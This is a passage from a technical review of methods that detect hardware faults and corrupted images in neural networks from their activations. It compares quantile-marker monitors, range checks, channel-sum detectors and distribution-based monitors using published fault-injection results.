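Subsets also work well when normal states lie close to a few patterns, as in the sensor placement method of Manohar and colleagues. *High-Dimensional Matched Subspace Detection When Data are Missing* (Balzano, Recht and Nowak, 2010) describes a test that reads a random subset of values, fits the r normal patterns to them, and raises an alarm if the fit leaves a residual. With r readings or fewer there may be no residual, but slightly more than r, on the order of r log r, are enough. For 10,000 values and 50 patterns, the paper's rule gives about 290 readings, and in noise-free simulations with more readings than that,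 the residual was always positive.

The guarantee requires the abnormal part to be spread across the signals. Balzano and colleagues measure this spread by coherence, which is N times the abnormal part's largest squared value divided by the sum of all its squared values. Coherence is 1 for an even shift and N for a single spike. The guarantee is useless for a single spike because most subsets of the signals would not contain it.

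### Concentrated and diffuse changes

A monitor needs different tests for the concentrated changes typical of memory faults and the diffuse ones typical of corrupted images, even if it reads every value. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the sum of squares with a test that uses only the largest value. To detect a single shifted value among N, the sum of squares needs a shift on the order of N^(1/4) standard deviations, while the maximum test needs about √(2 log N). For the example layer, these are about 30 and 5.2 standard deviations.

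The sum of squares detects diffuse changes better than the maximum test does. It is close to optimal when at least about √N values shift (896 in the example layer), whereas the maximum test is close to optimal when at most about N^(1/4) values shift (30 in that layer). These boundaries are rough because the theory describes very large N.

Between these cases, both tests can fail, and a method called higher criticism does better. It counts how many values exceed each of many thresholds and compares each count with the number expected on normal inputs. Among 802,816 independent Gaussian values, about 2,167 should lie more than 3σ from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 46. A count of 2,400 would be suspicious, even if no single value looked extreme. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that the method works without knowing in advance how many values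 shifted or by how much, and that it also works for a range of non-Gaussian data.

Reading fewer activations does little harm when the change is diffuse. If every activation shifts by the same amount in an unknown direction (some up, some down), the sum of squares over the full example layer detects a shift of about 0.09σ with 99% probability. With a random 1% of the activations, the shift has to be about 0.28σ to be detected as reliably. Reading 1% of the values thus makes the smallest detectable shift only about three times as large. If a single activation spikes, the same reduction lowers the chance of reading that activation from 100% to 1%.

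If all the shifts go in the same direction, a plain sum is better still. Arias-Castro proves that repeatedly measuring the equally weighted sum is close to optimal in this case. A channel sum is such a measurement, limited to one feature map. However, it stays the same if half the activations in the map rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1. Sums with random signs avoid most such cancellations but are less sensitive when all the shifts go in the same direction.

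The advantage of agreement is clear from Arias-Castro's lower bounds. Suppose S of N values shift by μ noise standard deviations each, and the monitor takes M noisy weighted sums. The probability of a false alarm plus the worst-case probability of a miss is then at least

- 1 − Sμ√(M/8N) if all shifts are upwards
- 1 − μ√(SM/8N) if each shift can go either way

When M is a tenth of N and both error probabilities are 1%, a single shifted value must move by at least 8.8 standard deviations to be detected. When 100 values shift, each must move by at least 0.88 standard deviations if their directions vary, or 0.088 if they all shift in the same direction.

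### Adaptive measurement

An adaptive monitor uses its first measurements to decide what to measure next. Arias-Castro's bounds apply to adaptive monitors too, and simple fixed measurements nearly reach these bounds, so adapting gains little when the measurements are weighted sums.

*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion for estimating a vector with few nonzero entries. In general, no adaptive strategy reduces the squared error by more than a logarithmic factor. In the hardest cases, the measurements run out before the strategy has found the nonzero entries. Adaptation does help when these entries are large enough to find early.

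Adaptive measurement also helps when the monitor reads single values instead of sums. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (Castro, 2012) studies noisy readings with a fixed total precision that the monitor can divide among the values as it likes. The smallest detectable shift in a few values grows with √log N without adaptation, but does not depend on N with it. For one shifted value, Castro's lower bound is about 2.5 standard deviations when the two error probabilities add up to 2%, compared with about 5.2 for the maximum test on the example layer. A procedure in *Distilled Sensing* (2010) achieves such gains by measuring all the values roughly, then repeatedly dropping the least promising ones and measuring the rest more precisely.

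This benefit does not carry over to activations, because it comes from measuring the same value again with less noise, and reading an activation twice gives the same number. A monitor can still adapt by reading a small subset on every image and the whole layer only when the subset looks suspicious. If the subset is 1% of the layer and 5% of normal images trigger a full reading, the monitor reads about 6% of the activations on an average normal image. But it misses any spike that leaves the subset unchanged.

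## Fault-injection tests of a two-marker monitor

Geissler and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how few markers a monitor needs. They damaged the input images, weights and activations of five vision networks, and trained decision trees to detect the damage from quantiles of the channel sums. For most of the networks, two markers from two layers did almost as well as several hundred markers from all the convolutional layers.

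### From feature maps to an alarm

Each layer's markers are the eleven quantiles of its channel sums. Summing discards an activation's position in the feature map, and taking quantiles discards which channel it came from. An anomaly that only moves activations within a feature map therefore leaves every marker unchanged. Geissler and colleagues add that rotating the image doesn't change the markers. This is exactly true only if rotating the image only rotates the feature maps, but most filters respond differently to a rotated edge.

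Before the monitor goes into operation, it processes a random fifth of the training images without any faults and stores the lowest and highest value of each marker. These two bounds, a_min and a_max, later serve to scale each new marker value a (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

- if a is at least a_min, f = tanh((a − a_max) / |a_max|)
- if a is below a_min, f = tanh((a_min − a) / |a_min|)
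- the scaled value is (f + 1) / 2

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the scaled value lies between 0 and 1. For a marker with bounds of 200 and 1,000, the results are:

| Observed value | Input to tanh | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 200 | −0.8 | 0.17 |
| 600 | −0.4 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,100 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 10^30 | about 10^27 | 1.00 |

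A scaled value above 0.5 means that the marker is above or below its fault-free range. This suits a decision tree, which compares one number at a time with a threshold, because a single comparison covers both directions. The threshold can also lie inside the fault-free range. In this example, a threshold of 0.45 flags values above about 900 or below 200.

The tree learns its thresholds from labelled examples. At each step, training selects the marker and threshold that best separate the classes, as measured by the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. The index is 0.5 for a group that is half faulty and half normal, and 0 for a group with only one class. Geissler and colleagues chose decision trees because a person can follow the comparisons that lead to an alarm.

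### Peak shifts and bulk shifts

Memory faults typically cause a large change in a few activations, which Geissler and colleagues call a peak shift, while corrupted images typically cause a slight change in many, which they call a bulk shift. In a layer with 256 channels, neighbouring quantiles are about 25 places apart in the sorted list of sums. One very large activation changes the top quantile but moves every other sum by at most one place, so the other ten quantiles barely change. If noise raises all 256 sums by 5%, all eleven quantiles rise by 5%, and perhaps none of them leaves its fault-free range.

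In the next layer, filters with a positive weight for the damaged channel produce very large positive values, and filters with a negative weight produce very large negative ones. As a result, many channel sums become extreme and the lower quantiles shift too. A monitor several layers later can detect the fault from any of many quantiles, but a monitor in the damaged layer needs the top quantile.

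### The experiments

Geissler and colleagues tested the object detectors YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, and the image classifiers ResNet-50 and AlexNet. They used two versions of each detector, one trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and one retrained on KITTI, which has street scenes recorded from a car. All five designs are now old, and none is a transformer.

The corrupted images had Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or reduced contrast, at several strengths. Each memory fault flipped a single bit in a weight or activation of a convolutional layer, with all numbers in 32-bit floating point. Each experiment used 100 test images and 100 random faults per image, for a total of 10,000 runs.

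The monitor had to detect silent data corruption (SDC). For a classifier, SDC meant that the fault changed the most likely class. For an object detector, it meant that the fault increased the number of missed objects or false detections in an image, even by one.

Runs that produced infinite or undefined numbers did not count, because a simple check catches them. Such numbers appeared among the activations in less than 1% of runs. They appeared more often when the monitor summed activations, in 0.2–5.1% of cases, because a few very large activations can add up to more than the largest number the format can hold.

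Few random bit flips cause SDC, so 10,000 runs produced only 100 to 300 examples. To get more, the researchers ran another 500 rounds with flips only in the three highest exponent bits. The effect of these flips depends on the original value. A weight of 0.5 becomes enormous if the top exponent bit flips, but almost zero if either of the next two flips. An activation of 3 becomes almost zero if the top bit flips, and about 5.5 × 10^19 or 1.3 × 10^10 if the second or third bit flips, respectively.

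*TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to plan experiments. It groups the values in a layer by how a bit flip is likely to affect them and concentrates the injections on the groups that most affect the failure rate. This cut the number of injections needed by a factor of up to 72, so a new study could cover all 32 bits with less computation.

### From 825 markers to two

The researchers trained the trees on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten training runs. These are the results for detecting SDC, whatever its cause:

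| Network and dataset | Full monitor: markers / layers | Precision / recall | Reduced monitor: markers / layers | Precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 825 / 75 | 96.1% / 98.4% | 2 / 2 | 93.4% / 96.7% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 825 / 75 | 97.4% / 99.2% | 3 / 2 | 92.0% / 96.8% |
| SSD, COCO | 429 / 39 | 96.6% / 98.3% | 3 / 3 | 94.9% / 95.9% |
| SSD, KITTI | 429 / 39 | 96.2% / 98.6% | 2 / 2 | 92.1% / 98.2% |
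| RetinaNet, COCO | 781 / 71 | 96.9% / 98.0% | 2 / 2 | 96.5% / 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, KITTI | 781 / 71 | 97.5% / 98.7% | 2 / 2 | 95.9% / 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 583 / 53 | 97.6% / 99.4% | 3 / 3 | 96.7% / 99.5% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 55 / 5 | 97.3% / 99.0% | 4 / 3 | 95.0% / 98.8% |

For YOLOv3 on COCO, the two-marker monitor cuts the number of markers by a factor of about 410 and the number of layers by a factor of about 38. Precision fell by 2.7 percentage points. Recall fell by 1.7 points, which doubled the share of SDCs that the monitor missed, from 1.6% to 3.3%. On KITTI, the share of YOLOv3 alarms that were false tripled, from 2.6% to 8.0%.

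RetinaNet lost almost no performance, and its recall rose by 0.2 points on both datasets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AlexNet needed the most markers although it is by far the smallest network. It has only five convolutional layers, so a peak has few layers to spread through, and the number of markers falls by a factor of only about 14 and the number of layers by about 1.7.

Geissler and colleagues also tested how accurately the trees classified the type of fault (noise, blur, contrast or memory), and some of these results were much weaker. About a quarter of the noise alarms for ResNet-50 were wrong, and the monitor found only 90.6% of the memory faults for RetinaNet on COCO.

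The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the number of markers. On YOLOv3 with KITTI, the full tree had 97.3% precision and 99.1% recall in identifying the fault type. A simple neural network had 86.0% precision and 95.7% recall, and adding three hidden layers raised its precision only to 91.7%.

### How the search chose the markers

To find a small set, Geissler and colleagues ranked the markers by how much each had reduced the Gini index in the full tree. They trained a new tree with only the top marker, then one with the top two, and so on. They accepted a tree if it kept at least 95% of both the precision and the recall of the full monitor. Trees with fewer markers performed almost as well as the full monitor, until very few markers were left and performance dropped abruptly.

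The ranking tends to exclude near-duplicates from the top places, much as pivoted QR does in sensor selection. Once the tree has split its examples using one marker, another marker with the same information adds little separation, so it gets a low rank.

The 95% rule can accept a reduced monitor that misses many more faults than the full one. The full monitor for YOLOv3 on COCO had a recall of 98.2% for the right fault type, and 95% of that is 93.3%, so a reduced monitor could miss 6.7% of faults instead of 1.8% and still be accepted. Most of the accepted trees did better than this, but a designer who needs very high recall should set the limit on missed faults directly.

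The researchers then tested whether other markers would work as well by removing the chosen markers from the full set and repeating the search, up to 24 times. Several different combinations met the 95% rule, so signs of a fault appear in more than one or two places in the network. The smallest combinations had two markers from two layers for every network except AlexNet, which needed four markers from three layers.

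The search doesn't prove that two markers are the minimum. Each round tried only one marker on its own, so an untried marker may pass alone. Each round also tried only the top-ranked pair, out of the 339,900 pairs that YOLOv3's 825 markers can form.

### One marker early, one late

In almost every network, one of the two markers had to come from the last few layers, because a monitor can't detect damage that happens after the last layer it reads. If faults are spread evenly over YOLOv3's 75 layers, a monitor whose last marker is in layer 60 misses every fault in the remaining 15 layers, or a fifth of the total. SSD was the exception, because most of its SDCs came from faults in earlier layers.

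The other marker works best in the first half of the network, where it helps to distinguish corrupted images from memory faults. A corrupted image disturbs activations from the first layer onwards, whereas a bit flip leaves earlier layers unchanged. If only the late marker is abnormal, the likely cause is a memory fault between the two markers. If both are abnormal, the cause could be the image or an early bit flip, and the size of the shift helps to tell them apart.

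The best quantile depends on the marker's position. Geissler and colleagues recommend a high quantile, such as the maximum, for the late marker, especially in AlexNet and SSD, where a peak passes through few layers before the output. A low or a high quantile can work in the early layer. The minimum is a poor choice for detecting peaks in networks with ReLU, which sets large negative activations to zero.

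### The values behind two markers

A monitor with two markers still reads every activation in two layers. The paper does not report what share of the network's activations this is, but it can be estimated from the layer sizes of ResNet-50. Most layers in the first half of the network hold between about 100,000 and 800,000 activations, and the last few hold 25,088 or 100,352. One early and one late layer together hold roughly 1–8% of the network's 11.1 million activations. The monitor therefore reduces the number of values read by a factor of roughly 12 to 90, far less than the factor of about 290 for markers.

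On their laboratory's web page, Geissler and colleagues say that the information in the activations "can be compressed by three to six orders of magnitude". This is plausible for the number of values the monitor keeps. In ResNet-50, reducing 11.1 million activations to 583 markers is a compression of about four orders of magnitude, and reducing them to two markers is nearly seven. The quoted range doesn't describe how many activations the monitor has to read, although the added time for the object detectors was still under 2%.

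A monitor can also read less by checking the layers only when something already looks wrong. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) does this with a network that can give its answer at several points. If any of these early answers is confident enough, the network returns it without further checks. Otherwise, the monitor compares the mean, standard deviation, quartiles and share of zeros of each layer's weights with stored values. The check can't detect a flipped activation because it reads only the weights.

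A monitor that checks only when the network's confidence is low may miss the worst faults. An enormous activation can raise one class's raw score so much that softmax gives that class a probability close to 1. The network would then be confident in a wrong answer, and the monitor would skip the check.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Faults are far rarer in normal operation than in the 2023 experiments. Suppose one image in 10,000 has an SDC, and the monitor detects 98% of SDCs and raises a false alarm on 0.3% of normal images. In a million images, it would detect 98 of the 100 SDCs and raise about 3,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 images. About 3% of its alarms (98 of roughly 3,100) would therefore be correct.

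If SDCs occur once per million images, about one alarm in 3,000 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at one SDC per 10,000 images, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The 0.3% is an assumption, based on true negative rates of 99.6–99.8% that Geissler and colleagues calculated separately for each fault type. Those rates are probably too favourable, because an image with blur counts as a negative for noise. The precision figures suggest a much higher false alarm rate. In a test set with the study's two-to-one ratio, say 200 SDCs and 100 fault-free images, the full monitor for YOLOv3 on COCO would catch about 197 SDCs and, with a precision of 96.1%, raise eight false alarms. If all eight were on fault-free images, the false alarm rate would be 8%. The same calculation gives nearly 14% for the two-marker version. At a rate of 8%, only about one alarm in 800 would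 be right.

Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the fault persists, as a flipped weight or a dirty lens does. With a false alarm rate of 0.3% per image and ten images a second, requiring two alarms in three images reduces false alarms from one every 33 seconds to about one an hour. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four alarms in six images would limit their own monitor, which has a false alarm rate of about 1%, to one false alarm per 9.2 million images, or about one every eleven days at ten images a second. Within twelve images, this rule would still catch the hardest-to-detect harmful weight fault 93.6% of the time.

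These calculations assume that false alarms are independent. Neighbouring frames in a video look alike, so one false alarm makes another more likely, and the real rate could be much higher.

### Faults outside the training data

The 2023 detector was trained and tested on the same types of fault, at the same strengths. Because each image has 100 injections, the same image can also appear in both the training and the test data unless the data are split by image. The results therefore show how well a two-marker monitor can recognise familiar faults, and they may overstate how well it would recognise others.

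Nobody appears to have published a replication. Ma and Bloom (2026) mention the study in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* as an example of an active check for SDC, but don't repeat it. Three other papers from 2026 test related monitors on unfamiliar faults.

The monitor of Sateesan and Dushku learns its ranges only from normal images, without examples of any fault. It did well on harmful weight faults but poorly on most corrupted images. At the highest corruption strength, it flagged 76.2% of images with reduced contrast and 15.3% of those with fog. It flagged 5.1% of images with impulse noise, and less than 2.3% for every type of blur and for the other types of noise.

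These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2023 study, because Sateesan and Dushku used a small classifier and eight different numbers, and counted every corrupted image, including those the network still classified correctly. There is still good reason to expect the difference. A peak shift goes far beyond the normal range, so a monitor can detect it without learning from examples. A bulk shift often stays within that range, in which case the detector needs labelled examples to set the threshold.

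Using more numbers sometimes made detection worse. Sateesan and Dushku also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which combines all the numbers into one measure of how unusual they are together. When the network's weights were heavily damaged, this distance detected 66.4% of cases using the eight numbers, but only 1.3% using the 128 channel means of the last convolutional layer. When contrast was severely reduced, the standard deviation of the input alone detected 82.4% of images, compared with 27.6% for the distance based on all eight numbers. When an anomaly affects only one or two numbers, adding others can hide it.

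In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compute nine statistics of the activations in every layer, including the mean, the variance and the share of values near zero. They trained a detector on an attack that picks the most damaging bits and tested it on random flips, and its accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.8%. When they moved trained detectors to other datasets, and in some cases to other networks, accuracy averaged 94.8%. These results are encouraging for unfamiliar weight faults, but the monitor uses far more than two markers, and its false alarm rate was 3–4% in tests with one to eight random flips.

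Detection accuracy was 95–98% for flips in the exponent, 90–93% for the sign and 70–75% for the fraction. Since 23 of the 32 bits belong to the fraction, random single flips should give an accuracy of at most about 81%. Rahaman and colleagues report 91.3%, so the two tests probably differed. The loss is among the most informative inputs to their detector, but computing it normally requires the correct answer. That answer isn't available in operation, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

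*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) uses only the raw class scores at the network's output. A small second network reads these scores to decide whether a fault has changed the prediction. For ResNet-50, it reads 1,000 scores, about one for every 11,000 activations in the convolutional layers. In tests with single bit flips, its recall was 92.3% and its false positive rate was 3.8%. The recall is lower than the reduced quantile monitor's 99.5%, but the faults were milder because the bits were flipped in a 16-bit format in which no weight can exceed 32. For the smaller MobileNetV3, the false positive rate was 12%.

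Cano-Páez and colleagues trained the second network only on single flips and then tested it with many flips at once. With one flipped bit per million, its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 99.6% for ResNet-50, perhaps because the damage became more obvious, but fell from 85.5% to 69.3% for EfficientNetV2-S. The 81.6%, measured without any flips, is barely above ResNet-50's own accuracy of 80.9%. This suggests that the method misses most ordinary misclassifications, which were not part of its training data.

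### Hardware faults beyond single bit flips

All the memory faults in the 2023 study were single bit flips, but real hardware can fail in other ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. The study ran 63 small test programs, including matrix multiplications, and compared the results with those from a defect-free processor.

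About half of the 600 million corrupted values were zero. Only 1% were infinite or undefined. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had a single flip, and the exponent bits flipped least often. These were defects in logic circuits, so the results don't contradict the single-flip model for memory. They do mean a monitor could detect enormous values well and still miss many other hardware faults.

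Defects in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the processor's main computing units. In a vision network, this would look more like a shift in many activations than a peak. Suppose half the activations in a layer become zero, and a marker with a fault-free range of 200 to 1,000 falls from 600 to 300. Its scaled value is 0.20, which is well inside the normal range. A tree trained only on bit flips and corrupted images may not flag the fault in that layer.

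Peak shifts are also less likely in networks with 8-bit integer weights, because a bit flip can change such a weight by at most half its full range. According to Ma and Bloom, most networks in commercial use already have reduced precision of this kind. In their simulations, they assume that about a third of particle strikes flip several neighbouring bits.

Carefully chosen bit flips can still ruin such a network. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack that reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with integer weights from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Their own detector was 96.9% accurate on attacks against an 8-bit ResNet-18 and 98.1% accurate on attacks against the 32-bit version. Activations can therefore reveal harmful faults even when no weight is extreme, but the detector used statistics from every layer, and the 2023 study tested its two markers only on 32-bit networks.

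## Fault-injection tests of monitors that check every layer

The two-marker monitor of Geissler and colleagues saves work by skipping most layers. Other monitors cover all or most of the network but keep each check simple. They need no search for the best layers, and they can catch a fault close to where it arises.

### Activation range supervision

The simplest check compares every activation with the smallest and largest values recorded for its layer. Engineers record these limits before operation by running the network on many fault-free images. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any activation falls outside its layer's limits. It can also replace that activation with the nearest limit or with zero, so that the network continues with a less harmful value.

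In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. They took the limits from 143,000 training images. The lower limit was always zero, and the upper limits ranged from 1 to 45 across the layers of ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16. Without faults, none of the 1,000 test images triggered an alarm, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

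The monitor stores only two numbers per layer and needs no trained detector. But it has to read nearly every activation, which takes about 11 million comparisons per image for ResNet-50.

In the main experiment, each image was tested with one random bit flip, either in a weight or in an activation (a "neuron fault"). A fault counted as silent data corruption (SDC) if it made the network misclassify an image it would otherwise have classified correctly. Precision and recall excluded runs with infinite or undefined numbers.

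| Network | Weight faults: precision / recall | SDCs from the top exponent bit | Neuron faults: precision / recall | SDCs from the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.0% / 100% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.0% / 100% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 100% / 98.9% | 99.5% | 91.3% / 99.4% | 24.5% |

Every run contained a fault, so a false alarm in this table is an out-of-range activation that left the prediction correct. The precision does not account for alarms on fault-free images.

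### Weight faults and neuron faults

Range checks suit weight faults because most weights are close to zero. The exponent field of 0.05, for example, is 01111010. Flipping the first bit raises the weight to about 1.7 × 10^37. Flipping a one makes it smaller, and flipping either of the other two zeros raises it to 0.8 at most. A flipped weight therefore tends to produce either an enormous activation, which nearly always changes the prediction, or a change too small to matter. The range check separates these two cases almost perfectly.

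Activations vary much more than weights, so more of the possible bit flips push an activation out of range. If an activation in VGG-16 is 100, flipping one of the middle exponent bits turns it into 25,600. This is far above every limit in the network, but only one value in one feature map has changed, so the network may still give the right answer. Alarms raised when the answer is still right explain the 82% precision for VGG-16.

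Weight faults also do more damage than neuron faults, because each weight contributes to a whole feature map. With ten bit flips per image, all in the sign and exponent bits, weight faults changed at least 50% of the predictions and neuron faults at least 32%. Setting out-of-range activations to zero reduced these rates to about 1% for weight faults and less than 0.5% for neuron faults. Setting them to the upper limit worked less well for weight faults, perhaps because a feature map filled with its maximum value is a strong false signal.

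Geissler and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images. Neuron faults in this network most often made it label a road user as background, which could lead a car to ignore a pedestrian. Correcting the out-of-range values reduced these dangerous errors about as much as it reduced the harmless ones.

### Changes that stay within range

A range check misses every fault that keeps all activations within their limits. More than 97% of the single bit flips in the 2021 study kept activations in range, but almost all of these were harmless. When a weight fault left ResNet-50's activations in range, the prediction changed in only about one run in 20,000. A minimum-and-maximum check did worse in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compared detectors on ten models with four kinds of error. The check caught 73% of the faults, with 7% false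 positives. The near-perfect recall for single bit flips may therefore not carry over to other hardware faults.

Mild image noise is harder to detect because the upper limit is the largest activation from 143,000 images, and most images stay well below it. Suppose the limit for a layer is 45 and the largest activation for one image is 20. Noise that raises every activation by 10% moves this peak to 22, so the monitor raises no alarm. Recording more normal images can only widen the range, which reduces false alarms but makes mild noise harder to catch. This is probably also why Sateesan and Dushku's monitor missed nearly all noisy images.

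### One sum per channel

A monitor can detect smaller changes by looking at many channels together. Christoph Schorn and Lydia Gauerhof, researchers at the engineering company Bosch, developed a monitor called FACER (feature activation consistency checker) for this purpose. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes how it works:

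1. Add up each feature map, in every layer, and join the sums into one long list.
2. Subtract from each sum its mean on normal images and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Pass the list to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which returns a score for how abnormal the image looks.

For a 40-layer classifier, the list has 5,704 numbers with ten classes and 5,794 with 100 classes, because it includes the class outputs. A version for a pedestrian detector takes 2,966 numbers from 27 layers. The convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have 26,560 channels in total, so they would produce about 46 times as many numbers as the 583 markers of the full quantile monitor. The ResNet-50 list would have one number for every 418 activations, but the monitor would have to read all the activations to compute the sums.

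The detector needs many weights but little arithmetic. Its first layer takes 5,704 inputs and has about 365,000 weights, compared with about 600,000 in the whole classifier it monitors. For ResNet-50, the detector would have 1.7 million weights and use each once per image, which would add about 0.04% to the arithmetic.

Gauerhof and Schorn tested FACER on small images with eight kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Training on all eight at the lowest strength gave an AUROC of at least 99% for every kind, averaged over the five strengths. They then left one kind out of the training data at a time and tested the detector on that kind:

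| Corruption left out of training | AUROC across three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, impulse or speckle noise | 99.9–100% |
| Pixelation | 94.6–97.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 83.5–91.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 80.5–87.5% |
| Increased brightness | 64.0–73.0% |

The four types of noise all add fine grain to the image, so a detector trained on three of them also detects the fourth. Changes in brightness are difficult to detect because normal photographs already differ in brightness. A dark photograph can remain darker than an ordinary daytime one even after strong brightening.

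A detector trained on a single kind of corruption can do worse than chance on another. When a detector was trained only on blur or reduced contrast, its AUROC for grainy noise was often close to zero, meaning it rated noisy images as more normal than clean ones. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so they shift the channel sums in opposite directions. A range check would avoid this error because it treats a value as abnormal only when it falls above or below the normal range.

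FACER also detected new kinds of object. The researchers used 100,000 photographs from an unrelated collection as examples of anomalies. When a classifier trained on one set of 100 classes received images from a different set of ten, FACER's AUROC was 96.5%, compared with 81.6% and 80.2% for two other methods. The average shift in each channel sum was small compared with its normal variation, so the detector had to combine many weak signals. Gauerhof adds that earlier experiments had detected bit flips from the same kind of channel sums. The monitor can therefore compute the sums once and pass them to several detectors, each trained for a different anomaly.

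### Comparing detectors with EFFECT

Monitors can summarise feature maps in ways other than channel sums and use detectors other than a small neural network. *EFFECT* (Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that tests such combinations automatically. The user supplies a trained network, a list of layers and examples of normal and abnormal inputs. The framework records the activations once, then tries seven detection methods with five ways of bringing feature maps to a common size, and measures accuracy, running time and memory use.

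The framework accepts any list of layers, but the published tests used only one early and one late layer. In the two classifiers tested, both designed for small devices, these layers had a combined 96 channels (MobileNetV2) and 1,048 channels (ShuffleNetV2). The normal inputs were 10,000 correctly classified photographs. The abnormal ones were 10,000 images of white noise, photographs of unfamiliar objects, and photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

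The most accurate detector for MobileNetV2 was a small convolutional network that read resized feature maps, which reached 90%. For ShuffleNetV2, the Mahalanobis distance on the maximum of each channel did best, at 93%. There were as many white-noise images as normal ones, in addition to the other anomalies, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored above 50%.

Channel maxima worked better than channel sums. With the Mahalanobis distance, replacing sums with maxima raised accuracy from 87% to 93% for ShuffleNetV2 and from 78% to 80% for MobileNetV2. A small neural network given channel sums, the combination used in FACER, put every image in the same class. With channel maxima, the same kind of detector reached 89% for ShuffleNetV2. Sums may have done worse because they are much bigger over large feature maps than over small ones, a difference that FACER removes in its second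 step.

The Mahalanobis distance would be hard to extend to every layer because it needs a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of channels. For ShuffleNetV2, Stammler and colleagues had to store about two million numbers. For all 26,560 channels of ResNet-50, a single matrix would have about 705 million entries, and estimating it reliably would take very many images.

These results are weak evidence about hardware faults. Stammler and colleagues used white-noise images to represent such faults, but white noise disturbs the whole input, whereas a flipped bit leaves the input and every layer before the fault unchanged. White noise was also the easiest class to recognise, while the misleading photographs were often confused with normal ones.

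### Distributions of activations

Dr. DNA, a monitor that Jiao and colleagues developed at Meta, adds more detailed checks to the range check. Before operation, it picks random units in each layer and records a histogram of each unit's activations on fault-free inputs. It also records one histogram for all the chosen units in the layer, as well as the layer's lowest and highest activations. During operation, it adds up three scores:

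- whether any activation is outside the layer's range
- how rare each chosen unit's activation is in that unit's own histogram
- how far the chosen units' activations, taken together, differ from the layer's usual distribution

The second score can detect faults that stay within the layer's range. Suppose a unit normally outputs values between 0 and 2, in a layer where other units reach 45. If a fault raises that unit's activation to 30, the value passes the range check but lies far outside the unit's own histogram. The score covers only the chosen units, but a corrupted weight usually affects many activations, so a random selection is likely to include some of them. Jiao and colleagues expect most corruption to occur in weights.

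Across ten vision models, Dr. DNA detected 95% of faults on average and more than 90% on each one, with 3% false positives. The range check detected 73%, so it missed more than five times as many faults. A simplified version of Dr. DNA without the scores for individual units detected only 16%, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing each unit with its own history. The 3% false positive rate is too high for continuous use unless the monitor waits for repeated alarms.

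### A comparison from language-model training

Hardware faults also affect the training of large language models. Jiao and colleagues report six cases of SDC in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed checks for this setting in *TrainSDC* and tested them with faults of very different sizes, which makes their results useful for comparison.

One check recomputes the queries and keys in every layer, the numbers that determine how much each piece of text draws on every other piece. Faults there do lasting damage to training but barely change the size of later activations, so a monitor that only checks for unusually large or small values would miss them. The second check covers other faults by measuring how much a block of the network changes the typical size of its activations. It runs in only four layers, out of 16 in Llama 3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen3-0.6B.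 Six processors train identical copies of the model on different text, and the check raises an alarm when one processor's measurement differs too much from the others.

Xia and colleagues corrupted between 10 and 100,000 values at a time on one processor, flipping four random bits in each value. The table gives the share of faults in the forward pass (the part of training that computes the model's output) that triggered an alarm:

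| Values corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |

In 1,628 fault-free steps across both models, there was one false alarm, a rate of about 0.06%.

Larger faults are easier to detect because the second check averages over many activations. A layer output in Llama 3.2-1B has about two million values for a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten corrupted values are 0.0005% of them, and 100,000 are about 5%. A lower threshold would catch more small faults but raise more false alarms. In a separate test of the second check on Llama, the lowest threshold caught all 48 of the ten-value faults but raised false alarms on 16.5% of normal steps. The next threshold reduced false alarms to 1.5% but caught only 35% of the faults.

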